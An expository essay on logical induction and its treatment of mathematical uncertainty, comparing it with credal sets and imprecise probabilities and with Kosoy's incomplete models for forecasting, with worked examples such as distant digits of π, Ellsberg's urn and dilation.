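# Sets of probabilities after logical induction: incomplete models, infra-Bayesianism and uncertainty about mathematics

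## Uncertainty about mathematics and what logical induction achieves

A person is logically uncertain about a statement when its truth follows from what they already know but they have not had the time or means to work it out. Examples include unproved conjectures, the output of long computer programs, and the far digits of constants such as π. Probability theory, the standard account of rational belief, does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. In 2016 five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published logical induction, a computable method that does. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language such as arithmetic and improves those probabilities over time. Later theorists proposed replacing the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set. Whether credal sets handle uncertainty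 about mathematics better than logical induction does is an open question.

A short program for calculating π would eventually print the decimal digit at position 10^100, without needing any observations of the world. The digit isn't random, but no computer will ever reach it by brute calculation, so a sensible person would say the chance that it is a 7 is about one in ten.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish uncertainty about mathematics from ordinary ignorance with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we did not see, or because we know the input but have not yet worked through the program. Thinking harder helps only in the second case, and mathematicians are often in that position with a conjecture. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes,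 Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2. The bound did not prove the conjecture, and they could not use probability theory to work out how much to raise their credence.

### Why probability theory cannot give one in ten

A probability distribution spreads a total weight of 1 over possible worlds, and the probability of a statement is the weight of the worlds in which it is true. The digits of π are the same in every logically possible world. So the statement "the digit of π at position 10^100 is a 7" has probability 1 or 0.

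The same result follows from one rule of probability theory: if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Suppose the digit is a 7. Then every true statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this observation to I. J. Good in 1950. The requirement that every theorem have probability 1 from the start is usually called logical omniscience.

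The standard argument for obeying the rules of probability makes this idealization hard to dismiss as harmless. The argument, known as the Dutch book, is that anyone whose credences break the rules will accept some package of bets that loses money whatever happens. This is too strong when applied to mathematics. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money off anybody who quotes 10%, so only the omniscient are safe, as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990. Ian Hacking had suggested in 1967 that the rule about implication should bind only once somebody has proved the implication. That permits 10%, but it also permits 93%, and the difficulty is to find what should guide belief before there is a proof.

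Logical induction keeps the bookmaker but limits his computing power, and his winnings count against the reasoner only if they grow without bound.

### The market and its traders

The set-up begins with a *deductive process*, a program that lists a growing finite set of theorems day by day. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The list grows slowly, and the aim is to have reasonable beliefs about mathematical statements well before the process proves or disproves them.

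The reasoner expresses those beliefs as prices. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On day *n* the reasoner must buy and sell that share at the price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, a fraction between 0 and 1. A price of 10 cents on the sentence about π is a sharp credence (a degree of belief given as one number) of 10%.

A *trader* is a betting strategy that gives, for each day, a rule for turning the history of prices, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. The rule must be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. The test covers only efficiently computable traders, meaning that a program can write out the rule for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

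Most shares have not paid out when a trader is judged, so logical induction values them using *plausible worlds*. A plausible world on day *n* is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") and makes every sentence on that day's list true. It does not have to be consistent with arithmetic, so until the list rules this out, there is a plausible world in which the digit at position 10^100 is both a 7 and a 3. Such worlds are allowed because a reasoner who cannot yet see a contradiction has no grounds for ruling them out.

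Now write $T_i$ for what the trader buys and sells on day *i*, cash included, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ for the value of a portfolio in the world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big)\;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

has a floor but no ceiling. In words: possible losses stay within a fixed limit, and possible gains do not. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. That one condition is the whole of the logical induction criterion.

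The simplest exploitable market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose the theorem reaches the list on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent 9.50 dollars, and in the worst plausible world the shares are worthless. From day 20 on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, and the profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. If the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars, and once the disjunction is on the list they are worth at least 10 dollars.

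Suppose a market prices our sentence about π at 60 cents, and the digit is really a 4. A trader who sells a share every day until the deductive process reaches the digit makes a lot of money, but only a finite amount, because the price then drops to zero. The logical induction criterion rules out mistakes that last for ever or recur for ever over an endless supply of sentences, but it allows a single mistake that ends, however late.

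### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every deductive process, some computable market passes such a test, even though there are infinitely many traders and each one sees the prices before it bets. The proof is short enough to sketch in full.

First, a program lists all the efficiently computable traders. For every whole number *b*, it makes a copy of each trader with a budget of *b* dollars, scaling down any order that could take the copy's losses past *b* in some plausible world. Then it adds all the copies up into one trader, the "trading firm", in which the copy of trader number *k* with budget *b* has weight $2^{-k-b}$. On day *n* only the first *n* traders take part, so a computer can calculate the sum.

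Second, a "market maker" looks at the firm's recipe for the day and picks prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Consider the rule that moves each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at that price (down, if it would sell) and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

$$p_\varphi \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p_\varphi + \text{firm's demand for } \varphi)\big).$$

The demand is continuous in the prices, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one list of prices that this rule does not change. If the firm buys a share at those prices, the share's price must be a full dollar, and if it sells one, the price must be zero, so neither trade can make money in any world. The program uses brute-force search to find rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day *n*, and therefore less than one dollar over all time.

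Suppose some efficient trader exploits this market. It is on the list, and with a large enough budget its orders never need scaling down, so its small but fixed slice of the firm earns without limit. The other slices can lose at most two dollars in total, so the firm would also earn without limit, which contradicts the ceiling of one dollar.

As a toy example, suppose the only share is the one on our digit and there are two traders. At price *p*, one demands 0.10 − *p* shares and the other demands 0.30 − *p*. If their weights in the firm are 1/2 and 1/8 respectively, their weighted demands cancel at a price of 14 cents. If we swap the weights, they cancel at 26 cents.

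The continuity requirement also handles self-reference. A sentence can be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would leave the market maker with no price to settle on. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must trade nothing at some price in between, and the market maker can settle on that price. For an infinite sequence of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices tend to 50 cents.

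### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements that earlier writers had placed on reasoning about mathematics. They designed the logical induction criterion to meet two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and ten more followed as theorems. Those ten theorems are the best evidence that the criterion captures something real. Nearly all the proofs construct a trader who would get rich if the prices lacked the property being proved.

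The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging from below *p* − ε to above *p* + ε, a trader could repeatedly buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 2ε each time and never risking more than one share.

**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices form a probability distribution. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A calculation settles our sentence about π, so its price will converge to 0 or 1.

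This alone is easy to achieve. A program that prices everything at zero and raises each theorem to a dollar when its proof is found also gets every theorem right eventually. Logical induction is interesting for the prices it assigns before proofs are found.

**Learning ahead of proof.** If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. So from some day on, the *n*th theorem has a price near a dollar by day *n*, even if its proof is not due for a billion years. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For each input *n*, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program would prove it, and the market comes to price these sentences near a dollar long before the runs finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this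 to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had good reason to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking enough of the earlier ones. Prices also come to reflect relations between sentences. For example, exactly one of the ten sentences giving the possible values of a far digit is true, and their prices come to add up to about a dollar before the digit can be computed.

**Prices approach frequencies when no better prediction is available.** A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if every efficient method of selecting infinitely many of them, including methods that use the market's prices, yields a proportion *p* of truths. For such a sequence, $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to *p*. If the prices kept falling below *p* − ε, a trader could buy each time and gain at least ε per share on average.

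This last theorem is the source of the 10% figure for digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues apply it to the digits at positions Ack(*n*, *n*), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out its value at *n* = 4 in decimal notation. If those digits look random in the sense just defined, which the theorem assumes and does not prove, the price on day *n* of "the digit at position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7" tends to 10%. The theorem does not apply to the plain sequence "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", because an efficient program can calculate digit *n* by day *n*, so the prices approach the actual answers, 0 or 1. Nor does any theorem about limits fix the price of a single member of a sequence. Our digit at position 10^100 belongs to many sequences of this kind, such as the digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, but it is only one early member of each.

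Calibration has a similar limitation. Among the sentences that a logical inductor prices near 80 cents, the proportion that are true tends to about 80% if it converges, but it may not converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides all the sentences in each block. Then 50 cents is the right price for every sentence, but after a block of true sentences, more than 90% of the sentences so far are true, and the prices look badly calibrated.

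### No trader has to know the truth

Theories of learning often assume that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. A learning problem is *realizable* if this assumption holds and *non-realizable* if it does not. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, the closest ancestor of logical induction, weighs every computable hypothesis about a stream of data. The usual proof that its forecasts approach the true probabilities assumes that one of those hypotheses is correct.

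An assumption of this kind cannot hold for mathematics, because a correct hypothesis would have to answer every arithmetical question correctly, and the work of Gödel and Turing shows that no computer program can. Logical induction does not need this assumption because its traders are not hypotheses about the whole of mathematics. A trader who finds φ at 30 cents and "not φ" at 50 can buy both for 80 cents and collect a dollar, whether or not φ is true and whatever it is about. Another trader might only compare the price of φ with that of "not not φ". Each trader corrects one small fault in the prices, and the market combines the corrections, which Garrabrant and colleagues regard as one of the main reasons the method works.

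The guarantees therefore hold even if no trader on the list has access to the truth. They rely on a comparison with efficient traders instead of realizability, so the prices may never reflect a pattern that no efficient trader can turn into unlimited profit.

### What logical induction leaves open

All of the guarantees hold "from some day on", and nobody can compute in general which day that is. Suppose a logical inductor had a computable bound, a day by which the price of any given theorem must have risen above 1 − ε for good. Then one could test any sentence for provability by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price below 1 − ε after the deadline, with ever smaller values of ε. The first search would find a proof of any theorem. The second would catch every other sentence, since its limiting price is below 1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no logical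 inductor has such a bound.

The running time is also far too long for practical use (its inventors call it "abysmal"), as one would expect of an algorithm that finds its prices by trying out lists of fractions. They did not intend anyone to run it. They present it as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run at all, and they hope it will lead to practical methods. A shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), also notes the poor convergence bounds and adds that the method is not a decision-making algorithm.

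That second drawback has two parts. First, a logical inductor cannot direct its own effort, so there is no way to make it concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture because a decision depends on the answer. Second, an agent that acts on the prices has no performance guarantee, such as a limit on its regret (the gap between what it obtains and some benchmark). Part of the trouble is that when an agent running a fixed program compares three actions, the program will output only one of them. For the other two, the agent has to work out what would follow from a false statement about its own output. The prices conditional on such a statement may well be sensible until it is refuted, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no theorem to show that they are.

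The logical induction criterion does not constrain early prices. In the toy market, our share cost 14 or 26 cents depending on which of two traders had the larger weight, and the real algorithm's prices on any given day likewise depend on the order in which somebody chose to list the traders. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days, even if every price on day 23 is set to zero. The deductive process settles the digit at position 10^100 after finitely many days, so a market that priced "it is a 7" at 90 cents on every day before then could satisfy the criterion just as well as one that priced it at 10 cents.

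## Intervals and sets of probabilities for mathematical statements

Since the logical induction criterion does not fix today's price for a single distant digit of π, a reasoner might decline to quote a single number. Statisticians and philosophers have an established way to do this. They represent a state of belief by a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and report the range of values that its members give. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who coined the name, wanted the averages included because he thought someone torn between two opinions should not rule out a compromise in advance.

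Let *f* be a gamble, meaning a payment that depends on how things turn out. Its *lower expectation* is the smallest expected value that any member of the credal set *C* gives it, and its *upper expectation* is the largest:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in C}E_p(f),\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in C}E_p(f).$$

If *f* pays one dollar when φ is true and nothing otherwise, these two numbers are the lower and upper probabilities of φ. Adding averages of distributions to a set changes neither bound, because the average of two expected values lies between them. But an average can lack a property that all the original distributions share, such as independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), one distribution gives each of two statements probability 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the statements as independent. Their average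 gives each statement probability 1/2 but gives the conjunction 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires.

### A buying price and a selling price

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book became the standard treatment, interpreted the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price at which a person is willing to buy it, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which they are willing to sell it. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda gives the example of a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. A green ball wins 10,000 euros, a red ball 5,000 and a black ball nothing. If the contestant knows only that there are no black balls, he can safely pay up to 5,000 euros for the draw, and he can safely sell the unseen prize for 10,000 or more. At any price in between, both buying and selling risk a loss.

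A logical inductor buys and sells at the same price, so it always has to trade. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* describes someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a bet that pays one euro if it wins, and will sell it for no less than 70 cents. This person may decline to buy or sell at 50 cents.

Prices for different gambles must still be consistent with each other. Suppose the host offers Miranda's contestant another prize on the same draw: nothing for green, 5,000 euros for red and 9,000 for black. The two prizes together never exceed 10,000 euros, so a contestant who pays 5,000 for the original prize and 5,500 for the new one is certain to lose money. A subtler mistake is to be willing to pay 5,000 for the original prize but refuse to sell the new one for less than 6,000. Selling the new prize for 5,000 leaves him at least as well off, whatever the colour, as buying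 the original for 5,000, so he should accept that price too. Walley called prices *coherent* if they avoid both mistakes. Each closed convex set of distributions (a credal set) yields coherent buying prices, and each coherent list of buying prices comes from such a set.

### Ellsberg's urn and the worst case

*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is ignorance that a reasoner does not express by probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. So the probability of drawing red is 1/3, and the probability of blue lies anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Consider four bets that each pay one dollar:

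| The bet wins on | Expected value in dollars | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution justifies both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

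In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that does justify both. The rule, *maximin*, is to choose the action with the highest lower expectation, which is the popular bet each time, as the last column of the table shows. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, credits them with explaining Ellsberg's experiments in this way. A rival explanation, which doesn't involve sets of probabilities, is that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the mixture.

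Maximin can also recommend an action that is not optimal under any distribution in the set. Suppose the probability of an event lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and you may take a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens, a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't, or 40 cents for certain. Each bet has a lower expectation of 30 cents, so maximin recommends the 40 cents. But under every distribution in the set, at least one of the bets has an expected payoff of 50 cents or more. As Wheeler notes, Levi's own decision rule, which allows only actions that are optimal under at least one distribution in the set, excludes the 40 cents and allows either bet.

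### Why an ordinary credal set shows no ignorance of mathematics

Ellsberg's urn could logically hold any number of blue marbles from 0 to 60, but each digit of π has only one logically possible value. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, define probability functions in the standard way, which implies logical omniscience. If every member of a credal set is such a function and gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1, then every member also gives every theorem probability 1.

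The lower and upper probabilities of "the digit at position 10^100 is a 7" are therefore either both 1 or both 0, so the interval has no width. Enlarging the set does not widen it, because every distribution we could add assigns the sentence the same probability. Such a set can express ignorance about the contents of an urn or about sentences that the axioms leave undecided, but not about anything a calculation would settle.

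This obstacle has attracted surprisingly little attention, I think because advocates of credal sets usually have a different kind of ignorance in mind.

 

Defenders of sets of probabilities hold that a person with unlimited powers of reasoning would still need a set if the evidence were poor. Defenders of sharp credences typically blame our failure to have them on a lack of computing power. In Levi's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* presents it, a person's body of knowledge contains all its own logical consequences, and every member of the credal set gives all of them probability 1. Miranda counts limited computing ability among the sources of imprecision, but as a reason why people cannot pin down their own probabilities exactly, not as a reason to give a theorem a probability below 1.

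Philosophers have worked on related problems, but none of the work described here gives a theory of imprecise belief about unproved theorems. I. J. Good, who noticed the problem of logical omniscience early, also held that most personal probabilities are known only to lie in some interval. Bradley (2017), in *Imprecise Bayesianism*, lists logical omniscience among the idealizations of the standard model of rational decision. Bowen (2021) uses imprecise credences for a sentence whose truth depends on the reasoner's own credence in it, and recommends suspending judgement where a logical inductor's prices would tend to 50 cents.

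### Members that respect only the logic worked out so far

We can avoid this obstacle by letting the members be distributions over the plausible worlds of day *n*, rather than over logically possible worlds. These plausible worlds are consistent with propositional logic and the theorems proved by that day. A theorem that nobody has proved yet is false in some of them, so a member can give it any probability.

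Sets of this kind can do useful work. Suppose a mathematician gives a lemma A probability 0.8, and has a draft proof that A implies B, which she trusts to degree 0.9. Her judgements cover four cases:

- A true and B false: this is the only case in which "A implies B" fails, so its probability is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.
- A and B both true: A has 0.8 in total, which leaves 0.7.
- A false and B true: some amount *z* between 0 and 0.2.
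- A and B both false: the remaining 0.2 − *z*.

So P(B) = 0.7 + *z*, which lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Nothing she has said determines *z*, so to give B a sharp credence she would have to add an opinion about what happens if the lemma fails. George Boole looked for such bounds in the 1850s, and Maurice Fréchet gave the general formulas for "and" and "or" in 1935.

If she finds a proof of A, and every member conditions on it, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If she instead confirms the proof that A implies B, the interval moves up to between about 0.78 and 1. It gets slightly wider because the doubtful 0.2 is now a larger share of the remaining probability.

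The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how logical deduction constrains an unknown probability distribution in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues say they work in the opposite direction, using probabilistic methods to approximate a distribution over logical facts.

### The distant digit again

Bounds from logic alone are much less useful for the digit at position 10^100. Until the deductive process settles the digit, it is 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others. One member puts all its weight on worlds where it is 7 and another on worlds where it is not, so the interval for 7 runs from 0 to 1. A proof that exactly one of the ten possible values is correct prevents any member from giving two values probability 1, but the interval for each value still runs from 0 to 1.

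Calculating other digits does not change the interval either. Even if we calculate the first million and find that about a tenth of them are sevens, propositional logic does not connect those digits with the distant one, so every combination remains plausible. A logical inductor does learn from the frequency, and for a sequence of unpredictable far digits, its prices for each digit being a seven tend to 10%.

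Logical induction does have a use for sets of probabilities, which can express its definition of exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation by what a trader's holdings are worth in every plausible world. The relevant credal set contains all distributions over the plausible worlds of day *n*. An average over worlds cannot fall below the value in the worst one, and it equals that value when the distribution puts all its weight on the worst world. The lower expectation of the trader's holdings is therefore their value in the worst plausible world, and the upper expectation is their value in the best. In these terms, a trader exploits the market if the lower expectation of its holdings stays above some fixed floor while the upper expectation grows without limit.

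Logical induction thus uses the worst case to judge traders, while the reasoner itself gives each sentence a single probability. That probability is the market price, which stays within the bounds apart from errors that vanish over time. A reasoner that offered to buy every unsettled sentence for nothing and sell it for a dollar would be just as safe from exploitation, but its prices would give no information about open questions.

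### Evidence that does not single out a number

The main argument for imprecise credences is that evidence is often too weak to justify a particular number. For example, a reasoner with sharp credences may well give heads probability 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed, even though the reasoner has no evidence about the second coin. With a credal set, the reasoner can keep 0.5 for the first coin and use the interval from 0 to 1 for the second.

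The argument also applies to mathematics. A price of 10 cents on a claim about a distant digit looks the same whether it reflects a million earlier digits or the order in which somebody listed the traders. Mathematicians also had no rule for deciding whether Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture by three percentage points or thirty.

Defenders of sharp credences answer that the difference shows up in how beliefs change. If we start with a uniform distribution over the coin's possible biases, one head moves the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3 for the untested coin, but only from 1/2 to about 0.505 for the tested one. So a reasoner with sharp credences keeps track of how much evidence there is. This reply cannot justify a preference for betting on the tested coin today, but people who think that preference is irrational will find the reply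 sufficient.

It is also hard to stay neutral with sharp probabilities. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* gives the example of a coin made by aliens. A reasoner gives each toss probability 0.5 of landing on side 1, and raises this to 0.51 after seeing side 1 once. The probability that the first two tosses both land on side 1 is then 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255, so the reasoner is nearly 75% sure that they won't both do so, without any evidence about the coin. A credal set can give the interval from 0 to 1 both to the claim that the first toss lands on side 1 and to the claim that the first two tosses do.

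### Inertia: an interval that never narrows

Complete neutrality has a price, which philosophers call *inertia*. Suppose a member gives a conjecture H the probability *h*, and some evidence E has probability $p_1$ if H is true and $p_2$ if it is false. After learning E, that member's probability for H is

$$\frac{p_1h}{p_1h+p_2(1-h)}.$$

If E is nine times as probable when H is true as when H is false, a member that began at 0.5 moves to 0.9, one that began at 0.1 moves to 0.5, and one that began at 0.01 moves only to about 0.08. Every member moves up, but if the starting values filled the whole interval from 0 to 1, the new values fill it too. The same happens after any amount of evidence that doesn't settle the question.

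Walley accepted this as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance and recommended starting from slightly less ignorance. Susanna Rinard likewise argues that the interval from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Starting from a slightly narrower interval works well in simple cases. If the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99, three independent pieces of evidence as strong as E raise its lower end to 0.88, and a fourth raises it to about 0.985.

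It would even let a credal set learn the frequency of sevens in π. Suppose each member of the set treats the digits as draws from a bag with an unknown share of sevens, and starts with a record of imaginary draws. If these records can be any length, the set never learns the frequency. After a million real digits with 100,000 sevens, a member that started with a billion imaginary draws, none of them sevens, still gives the next digit only a 0.01% chance of being a 7. If the records are limited to two draws, the same million digits leave an interval around 10% that is about two millionths wide.

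Inertia can therefore be avoided, but the fix brings back some of the arbitrariness that credal sets were meant to remove. There is no obvious reason to choose two imaginary draws over twenty, or 0.01 over 0.001. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* raises this objection for those who want evidence alone to determine belief, and proposes a method of Henry Kyburg's that infers intervals from statistical data instead of updating a set of starting opinions. Others would drop members that gave the evidence a very low probability, but there is no settled threshold. Elkin, who defends sets as a model of complete ignorance, also concludes that they have shortcomings as a basis for inductive reasoning. The π example also assumes that digits behave like draws from a bag. A logical inductor does not build in that assumption, so its prices can also come to reflect any efficient method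 of predicting the digits.

### Dilation: learning that widens an interval

New information can also make an interval wider, an effect called *dilation*. Here is a mathematical version of a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. A friend has run a long program and knows whether its output is even or odd. You have the code but have not run it, and your probability for "even" is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Your friend takes a fair coin, writes the correct answer on the heads side and the wrong answer on the tails side, and paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which. Your friend then tosses the coin, and it lands with "even" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

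Before the toss, every member of your credal set gave heads probability 1/2. The word "even" faces up if the output is even and the coin lands heads, or if the output is odd and the coin lands tails. A member that gives an even output probability *x* therefore gives this event probability *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1/2. Given that "even" faces up, this member's probability for heads is (*x*/2)/(1/2) = *x*. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, seeing "even" spreads your credence in heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Seeing "odd" would have the same effect.

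White takes this as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences, because it is strange to begin with a sharp 1/2 if you know that your credence in heads will spread whatever you see. The best reply is that the word facing up is evidence about the coin that you can't yet interpret. Anyone who then ran the program would know how the coin had landed. The two possible observations also leave you with different credal sets, even though the interval for heads is the same. After you see "even", every member of the set treats heads as equivalent to an even output, and after you see "odd", to an odd output. The interval alone doesn't show this difference, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating it as the whole of a person's belief.

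The reply explains the wider interval, but the practical problem remains. Suppose you can buy a bet for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. Before you see the coin, the purchase has a lower expectation of 10 cents, so under maximin you buy. After you see either word, its lower expectation is minus 40 cents, so you decline. You would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to look at the coin before deciding, even though looking is free and the information is relevant.

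## Incomplete models: logical induction rebuilt to learn partial regularities

A convex set of probability distributions can be one of many hypotheses that a reasoner tests against data, as well as a state of belief. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in 2017 by applying the market method of logical induction to ordinary forecasting instead of logic.

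Her main example is a stream of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. The first bit of each pair can come from any source, such as a coin toss, the binary digits of π, or an adversary who has studied the forecaster and wants it to fail. Someone who has watched a few thousand pairs should be almost sure that the next two bits will match, even with no idea whether they will be 00 or 11.

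An ordinary probabilistic hypothesis gives every event a probability, so it has to take a position on the first bit of each pair too. An *incomplete model* fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents it as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. If we number the bits from 0, the copying model is

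$$M=\{\mu : \mu(x_{2k+1}=x_{2k})=1 \text{ for every } k\}.$$

One member sets each pair by a fair coin toss, and another gives probability 1 to an endless string of zeros. The set is convex because any average of two distributions that give the copying probability 1 also gives it probability 1. The model assigns no probabilities to its members, so Kosoy calls it a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty.

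### The market without the logic

In a 2019 forum discussion, Kosoy said that logical induction had helped move her away from pure Bayesianism and towards incomplete models, but that she didn't think logic was the important part. The traders in a logical induction market may illustrate what she meant. A trader that only compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ" relies on one regularity and doesn't estimate how likely φ itself is.

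She had begun by rewriting the construction so that logical sentences became one case among many. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, replaces each part of the original as follows:

| Logical induction | The generalization |
|---|---|
| an assignment of true and false to all sentences | a point of some compact space, such as an infinite sequence of bits or of numbers between 0 and 1 |
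| the list of prices on day *n* | a probability distribution over that space |
| a share in a sentence | any continuous function on the space |
| the theorems on the list by day *n* | a closed set of points that are still possible, which shrinks over time |
| no efficient trader exploits the market | the market dominates every trader on a countable list |

A share can now pay any amount that depends continuously on the outcome, rather than only a dollar or nothing, and its price is its expected value. (Garrabrant and colleagues needed a separate construction for expected values.) A market *dominates* a trader if the trader's possible gains stay bounded whenever its possible losses do. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of traders there is a market that dominates them all. She gets this generality by ignoring computation, so neither the traders nor the market has to be computable.

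In the paper on incomplete models, the market becomes a *forecaster* and the traders become *gamblers*. The observations come from a random process instead of a fixed list of theorems. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer used a similar method, "defensive forecasting", in 2005 to find a probability for the next bit. After each observation, Kosoy's forecaster outputs a distribution over the entire infinite future.

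### Partly realizable problems

In a realizable problem, one of the forecaster's complete hypotheses is true. How long Bayesian inference takes to learn depends on the prior probability of that hypothesis, but after that its forecasts are reliable, even for the distant future. But this requires the environment to be simpler than the forecaster, because a forecaster that calculates with all its hypotheses needs more computing power than any one of them. If a machine more powerful than the forecaster chooses the free bits in the copying example, no complete hypothesis in the family is likely to be true.

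Methods for the unrealizable setting assume nothing about the environment and guarantee that the forecaster will, in the long run, do about as well as the best hypothesis in its family. But Kosoy notes that this usually works only for short-term forecasts, because there is too little data to train long-term ones. A forecast for a hundred days ahead can be scored only after a hundred days.

Incomplete models lie between the two settings. The environment must satisfy at least one model in the family, so the problem is still realizable to that extent. Within that model, however, an adversary may pick any distribution, even one that depends on the forecasts. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, an informal outline of the project, explains the motive, which is that an agent might quickly learn a simple model of a very complex environment and then use it for long-term planning.

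MIRI's 2018 announcement of the result, *New paper*, highlights predictions about environments at least as complex as the agent. The forecaster still has to be more complex than its hypotheses, but the hypotheses no longer have to be as complex as the world.

### The convergence theorem

To say that a forecast converges to a model, we first need to update the model on the observations so far. When each observation has finitely many possible values, we can do this by conditioning every distribution in the model that gave the data a positive probability, then adding the boundary of the resulting set. After the bits 1, 1, 0, the updated copying model contains every distribution over sequences that begin 1, 1, 0, 0 and go on copying.

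For other kinds of observation, Kosoy accepts any "regular upper bound", a rule that assigns a convex set to each history, meets a closure condition, and almost surely includes the updated version of every member. Such a bound can be so large that converging to it is trivial, as with the set of all distributions.

We also need a distance between forecasts. Kosoy uses the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric*, a close relative of the "earth mover's distance":

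$$d(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{f}\big(E_\mu[f]-E_\nu[f]\big).$$

Here *f* ranges over payoffs whose largest absolute value and steepness add up to at most 1. Steepness is the most that *f* can change per unit of distance between two sequences. Two forecasts are close if every such payoff has similar expected values under both.

This metric has to change as observations come in. Suppose two sequences that first differ at position *m* are at distance $2^{-m}$. After 20 observations, all the sequences still possible agree on their first 20 bits, so they lie within about a millionth of each other. Any two forecasts that fit the data are just as close, even if one is certain that the next pair will match and the other is certain that it won't. With a fixed metric, every forecaster would converge to every model that the data had not refuted.

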